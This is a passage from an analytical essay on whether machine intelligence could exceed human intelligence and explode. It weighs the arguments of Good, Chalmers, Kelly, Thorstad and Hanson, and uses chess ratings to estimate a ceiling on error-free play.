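Good's definition doesn't require intelligence to be one quantity. It compares the machine with people one activity at a time and requires the machine to be better at every one. The word "better" in step 3 is a problem because a new machine might be better at chess but worse at designing machines, which would stop the chain. Step 4 requires each machine to be better than the last at designing machines, and by enough that the improvements don't dwindle.

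### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics would have to say which part they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has three premises, each with the proviso that no disaster or decision prevents it:

| Premise | Claim | What it requires of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Within centuries there will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human | A single order that includes machines and people |
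| Extension | Within decades of that, some machine will be more intelligent than the most intelligent human | The same order |
| Amplification | Within decades of that, some machine will be as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse | Distances or ratios as well as an order |

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. He supports the second by arguing that people can usually improve a technology once they have it. Ordinary reproduction is an exception, since getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. The third premise depends on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

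An intelligence explosion depends on whether the gains from one generation of machines to the next stay large enough. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

Whether there is an intelligence explosion also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If intelligence grows by 10% a generation, its logarithm grows by the same amount each time, so a graph of the logarithm is a straight line and shows no explosion. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. He answers that the measure should fit people's intuitions about how much more intelligent one system is than another. Those intuitions may not be reliable enough for this,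 since even IQ scores don't measure how much more intelligent one person is than another.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers reports a teacher's observation, made in an audience at Berkeley, that Good's reasoning seems to work for teaching too. A "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could teach even better teachers, who could do the same in turn, leading to a teaching explosion. Chalmers suspects that proportionality fails here, because a teacher who is 10% better needn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils' brains have limits. A defender of Good has to show that designing machines differs from teaching.

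### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers knew that many people deny that intelligence is one thing, so he also gave a version that does without it. It requires three things:

- People can build machines that have more of some capacity, G, than people have.
- More G brings at least proportionately more ability to build systems with G.
- Some other capacity that people care about, H, becomes as great as you like once G is great enough.

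G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. Neither has to be intelligence, and there may be no such thing as intelligence in general.

This removes the assumption that intelligence is one quantity, but G still has to be a quantity, because "proportionately" has no meaning for something that can only be ranked. Michell's objection to IQ therefore applies to programming ability too, unless someone finds a natural unit for it. The time a system takes to complete a standard job would provide one, though it measures only part of what makes a good programmer.

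The link between G and H is the other weak point. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but as Chalmers says, correlations among humans needn't hold among machines. The general factor in language models gives his argument some support, although shared training data may explain much of it. He thinks programming ability is more plausibly linked to scientific ability than to happiness. H could still rise if the machines improved only at building systems that have H.

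### Better at every task

A simpler way for a machine to be more intelligent than people is to be better at every relevant skill, which doesn't require a single scale. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, illustrates this with baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, and hit with both accuracy and power. These are different skills, but every major-league center fielder is better than the post's author at all of them, and so is clearly the better center fielder.

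If a machine beats every human at every task of interest, it gets a higher total score than any human however the tasks are weighted, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Stretching or squeezing the scale for any task doesn't change this. So a machine can exceed human intelligence in this sense even if *g* is only an index, and even if Michell is right that psychologists can only rank people.

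The drawback is that most comparisons have no winner. Suppose two people picked at random take ten tests. If the tests were unrelated, one person would beat the other on all ten in only 0.2% of pairs. If every two tests correlated at 0.5, which is roughly what psychologists find, that would rise to 18% of pairs (2 ÷ 11, assuming scores follow bell curves). A general factor therefore makes all-round superiority about ninety times more common, but in the other 82% of pairs each person still does better on at least one test.

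The choice of tasks also matters, because adding a task to the list can end a machine's all-round superiority but never create it. A reader commented on the CITP post that everyone knows which skills make a good center fielder, and wondered whether anyone knows which skills make up intelligence.

### Kelly's objection

CITP's post was a reply to *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on The Technium by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is unintelligent in other ways. The New Atlantis praised the essay for attacking "false reification", the mistake that Gould accused psychologists of making.

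Kelly may well be right about the animals, but his conclusion doesn't follow. One thing can be better than another in every dimension at once, as the example of the center fielder shows.

Kelly also doubts that any single machine will manage this. He notes that various machines can run, lift and cut better than people, but after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything. He attributes this to trade-offs: a device that does many things does none of them as well as a specialist. This holds for tools like penknives, but a machine only has to beat people, not specialized machines. A good decathlete loses to the specialist in each of the ten events but would still beat nearly everyone else at all ten. Programs are also easier to combine than physical machines such as cranes and lathes. For example, a language model that plays chess badly can run a chess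 program.

Kelly has a stronger point when he asks why humans can't already be at the maximum of intelligence, since every physical quantity seems to have a limit. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit. Large brains need a lot of energy and make birth dangerous. These constraints give his reply some support because they limit only human bodies, though data centres have constraints of their own.

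### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful argument against what they call the linear model, the idea that all intelligent beings have a place on one line:

1. General intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments.
2. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
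3. No one has a principled way to list them and decide how much each should count.
4. So any single score is arbitrary. One model might give a system 3.56, and an equally reasonable model would give it something very different.

They add that predictions of exponential growth need a single scale of intelligence for the graph's vertical axis. The scale must also measure how far apart levels of intelligence are, because a ranking alone would not show whether growth was exponential.

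Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines to have "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some things, worse than human at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. An image program might, for example, mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On the linear model, such a mistake shows that the program is far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it shows only a blind spot, and they point out that nobody doubts human intelligence just because people fall for optical illusions. By the same reasoning, they warn that a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has the broad abilities that tend to go with such a score in people.

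Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works well against a single score for machines and humans together. It is less convincing about people, because it relies on Gardner's view that different intellectual skills are only weakly related, and tests of his theory found a large general factor. The argument also doesn't rule out a machine that is better than people at everything, since the arbitrary weights given to different skills matter only when machines are better at some and people at others.

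They do think such a machine is unlikely. They expect people to stay ahead at some things as long as machines and brains are built so differently. Recent evidence for this prediction is mixed. Some tasks have stayed hard for machines, but their scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within six months.

They also complain that human standards are a parochial way to judge intelligence, since nobody thinks less of people for failing to detect electric fields in water. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had raised a similar objection with Chalmers, who replied that a human-centred measure will at least capture something humans care about. A machine that outdid everyone at science, persuasion and war would still be a concern even if it lacked some animal skills, such as finding acorns.

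### Whether intelligence can keep growing

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes that it would then grow quickly by several orders of magnitude. He thinks a claim that extraordinary needs very strong evidence, and he has several reasons to expect growth to slow:

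- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (after inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one.
- One slow part can hold everything up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be improved, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.
- Resources and the laws of physics impose limits. Some transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
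- Large increases in computing power have produced modest improvements. Over the years, exponentially more computing has brought at best steady, linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and similar tasks.

Thorstad also finds Chalmers's evidence for proportionality thin. Chalmers says that Turing was only slightly more able than an average human, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing much. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that intelligence is different from skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

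Thorstad's argument from performance is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. In the Elo system, which most chess organisations use, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly when measured by rating and exponentially when measured by that ratio. He could fairly reply that his opponents have to say which scale matters for designing better machines, which nobody has done.

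The falling productivity of research is a better objection, but chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades by hiring more researchers, even as each one achieved less and less. Machines that could do research might keep the supply of researchers growing for longer than companies can. Chalmers's argument requires growth to continue only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Thorstad's objections make a sudden explosion doubtful, but they do little to weaken the claim that some machine will be more intelligent than any human.

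### One big insight or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson also doubts a sudden explosion, for a reason closer to the disputes about *g*. In a 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, he argued that "intelligence" was mostly a name for a large collection of useful tools and knowledge, which accumulate through many small insights. No single discovery would then let one machine race ahead. AI would improve much as an economy grows, with thousands of teams improving different parts, trading with each other and copying each other's successes.

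Yudkowsky replied that human brains aren't very different from chimpanzee brains, and evolution produced the differences in a few million years, yet humans went to the moon. He concluded that a few changes in design can improve almost everything at once. Hanson gave much of the credit to culture, which lets people build on what others have learned. Yudkowsky later returned to the distinction between a local intelligence explosion, inside one project, and a distributed one.

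Hanson's picture resembles Thomson's small elements, and Yudkowsky's is closer to a general ability. Evidence from language models so far gives some support to both. Making a network bigger improves its performance on many tests at once, which suggests a common cause. But several companies have made this and other discoveries at about the same time, at enormous expense, and none is far ahead of the rest. Hanson's view concerns how fast machines would improve and who would own them. Even on his view, enough small insights could together produce a machine more intelligent than any human.

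He also thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising test scores and cultural progress would take people to the same level anyway. Chalmers replied that three IQ points a decade would add only about 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

### Growth in the models of *g*

The mutualism model, one of the theories that explain the general factor without a general ability, allows for an intelligence explosion without any single quantity called intelligence. In that model, the boy whose two abilities levelled off at 14.3 would have reached 100 on each if the coupling between them had been 0.9 instead of 0.3. With a coupling of 1, they would never have stopped growing. Chalmers likewise notes that two capacities might amplify each other even if neither amplifies itself. Human abilities level off, so the couplings in people must be too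 weak to sustain endless growth, but nobody knows how strong they would be in machines that could rewrite themselves.

Process overlap theory suggests a different course, in which rapid improvement soon levels off. Suppose a machine has a 0.99 chance of knowing what a question requires but only a 0.3 chance of keeping track of the task. It will succeed about 30% of the time on almost any subject. If engineers raise the second probability to 0.9, its success rate will jump to 89%, which observers may take for an intelligence explosion. But even if the machine then kept track of the task perfectly, its success rate could rise only about ten more percentage points.

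### A flawless human and a flawless agent

Even if intelligence is only the absence of stupidity, that doesn't mean machines can't get far beyond us. The argument that they can't, because the most they can do is have no stupidity, confuses two kinds of perfection.

On the damage account, the most intelligent possible human is someone with no harmful variants. That person might be far more intelligent than anyone alive, as the calculation for a flawless genome showed, but would still have a human brain, with slow nerve cells and room for only a few items in working memory. A machine doesn't have those limits, so the damage account sets no upper limit on machine intelligence. It also gives no reason to expect machines to surpass us, because it explains why people differ, not how thinking works.

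If the low-end account is true, the tests can't distinguish between levels of intelligence above a certain point, so a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still get the same score as a bright student. Taleb's version also suggests that extra intelligence might be of little use to a machine if it is of little use to people above the average. The evidence that higher scores continue to bring benefits counts against this within the human range, but it doesn't establish what happens beyond that range.

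Only the error account seems to limit machines themselves, because an agent that never makes an error can't improve. But this limit is near the human level only if people make few errors, which depends on the task. Any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. In chess, researchers have tried to work out how good a perfect player would be.

### Zero error in chess

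Chess ratings normally come from results. Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), derived them from the quality of people's moves, which they judged with a chess program running at high depth. Players rated 2700 lost an average of about 0.057 per move, on a scale based on the value of a pawn, and players rated 2200 lost about 0.088. A straight line through such figures gives

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

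Chess seems to have a ceiling, and the best human is well below it. A player who made no errors would be rated 3571, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. At his best, Carlsen would score about 2% against the error-free player. The gap between them is as large as the gap between Carlsen and a strong club player rated about 2190.

The figure of 3571 is shaky, though, because it comes from extending a line 871 points beyond the data, which span only 500 points. Regan (2023), in *should these quantities be linear*, reports that the relationship still looked straight between 1600 and 2700, but was clearly curved once he included players from 1000 to 2800.

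The standard was also a particular program, Rybka 3, which later programs can easily beat. A player with no errors by that standard would always play the move Rybka 3 ranked highest, and would be about as strong as the program. In Go, too, stronger programs exposed errors that no professional had noticed.

The answer is very different if researchers instead measure error by how often a player chooses the move the program ranks first. The straight line then reaches 100% at a rating above 5000. But leading programs choose the same best move only about 75% of the time, often because several moves are equally good, so a perfect player wouldn't always match any one of them.

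A better argument uses draws. If a player rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, the player would score 1%, and by the Elo formula the opponent would be rated no more than 800 points higher, at about 3600. Stockfish 17, a program from 2024, is already rated in the 3600s. If it could draw about half its games against perfect play, perfect play would be rated in the 3800s. The estimate probably can't be narrowed beyond a range of 3500 to 4000.

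Even this comparison mixes two kinds of rating, because programs get theirs mostly by playing other programs. Wise (2021) argues that the rating system needs changes before it can rate humans and machines together, partly because machines train on many more games than people play. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo with a Go rating of 5185.

A perfect chess player might not have the highest rating either. In a drawn position, any move that keeps the draw is free of error, but some of those moves set the opponent harder problems than others. A flawless player who sets traps will beat weaker opponents more often than an equally flawless player who doesn't.

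### Limits on errors and limits on achievement

Marcus Hutter considered whether intelligence has an upper bound in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). It does by the measure he devised with Legg, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. An explosion on such a measure would have to slow down as machines got close to the maximum, but nobody knows where people are on that scale.

But a ceiling on accuracy needn't limit what a machine can do. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task. An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If it gets 0.1% wrong, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps, and at 0.01%, 6,931 steps. Accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.99%, but the tasks become a hundred times longer, and their length could keep growing without limit as errors approached zero.

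An error count also leaves out advantages that hardly vary among people. Two flawless chess players would be equal by that standard even if one took a second over each move and the other took a year. A program that thought as well as a good scientist but a hundred times faster could do forty years of work in five months. It could keep a library in memory, and its owners could run a thousand copies the day after they finished training it. People hardly differ in these ways, so a theory of why people differ can't rule out machines having these advantages.

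In his argument, Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. But he thinks a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years would be almost as far above us as a superintelligence. Hutter pointed out that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. If a machine solves in a minute a problem that would take a person ten lifetimes, it makes little practical difference whether we call it intelligent or fast.

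Kelly's warning against "thinkism", the belief that more thinking can solve any problem, is fair. Reading and reflection alone won't show how cells age, because someone has to run experiments and wait for the results. If that waiting takes up a tenth of a research project, infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster. Mathematics and programming involve less waiting than medicine, so machines could exceed humans in those fields much sooner.

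| Conception | Does it permit "more intelligent than any human"? | What an intelligence explosion would also need |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Yes, if machines can have the same ability | More of the ability brings proportionately more skill at building machines that have it |
| Several separate abilities | Yes, if one machine is ahead in all that matter | Skill at design amplifies itself and the other abilities follow |
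| Sampling | Yes, with more or better elements | Machines find new elements faster than these get harder to find |
| Mutualism | Yes | Couplings strong enough that growth doesn't level off |
| Process overlap | Yes, once no shared process holds the machine back | A source of growth besides removing bottlenecks |
| *g* as an index | Yes for chosen weights, and for all weights if the machine is ahead in everything | A real capacity that machines can amplify |
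| Damage account | Yes, because its ceiling applies only to humans | Designs that keep improving, about which the account is silent |
| Low-end account | Yes, though ordinary tests couldn't show it | Ability that keeps growing, and stays useful, above the range of the tests |
| Error account | Yes, wherever people still make errors | A distant ceiling, or growth in speed and in the length of tasks |
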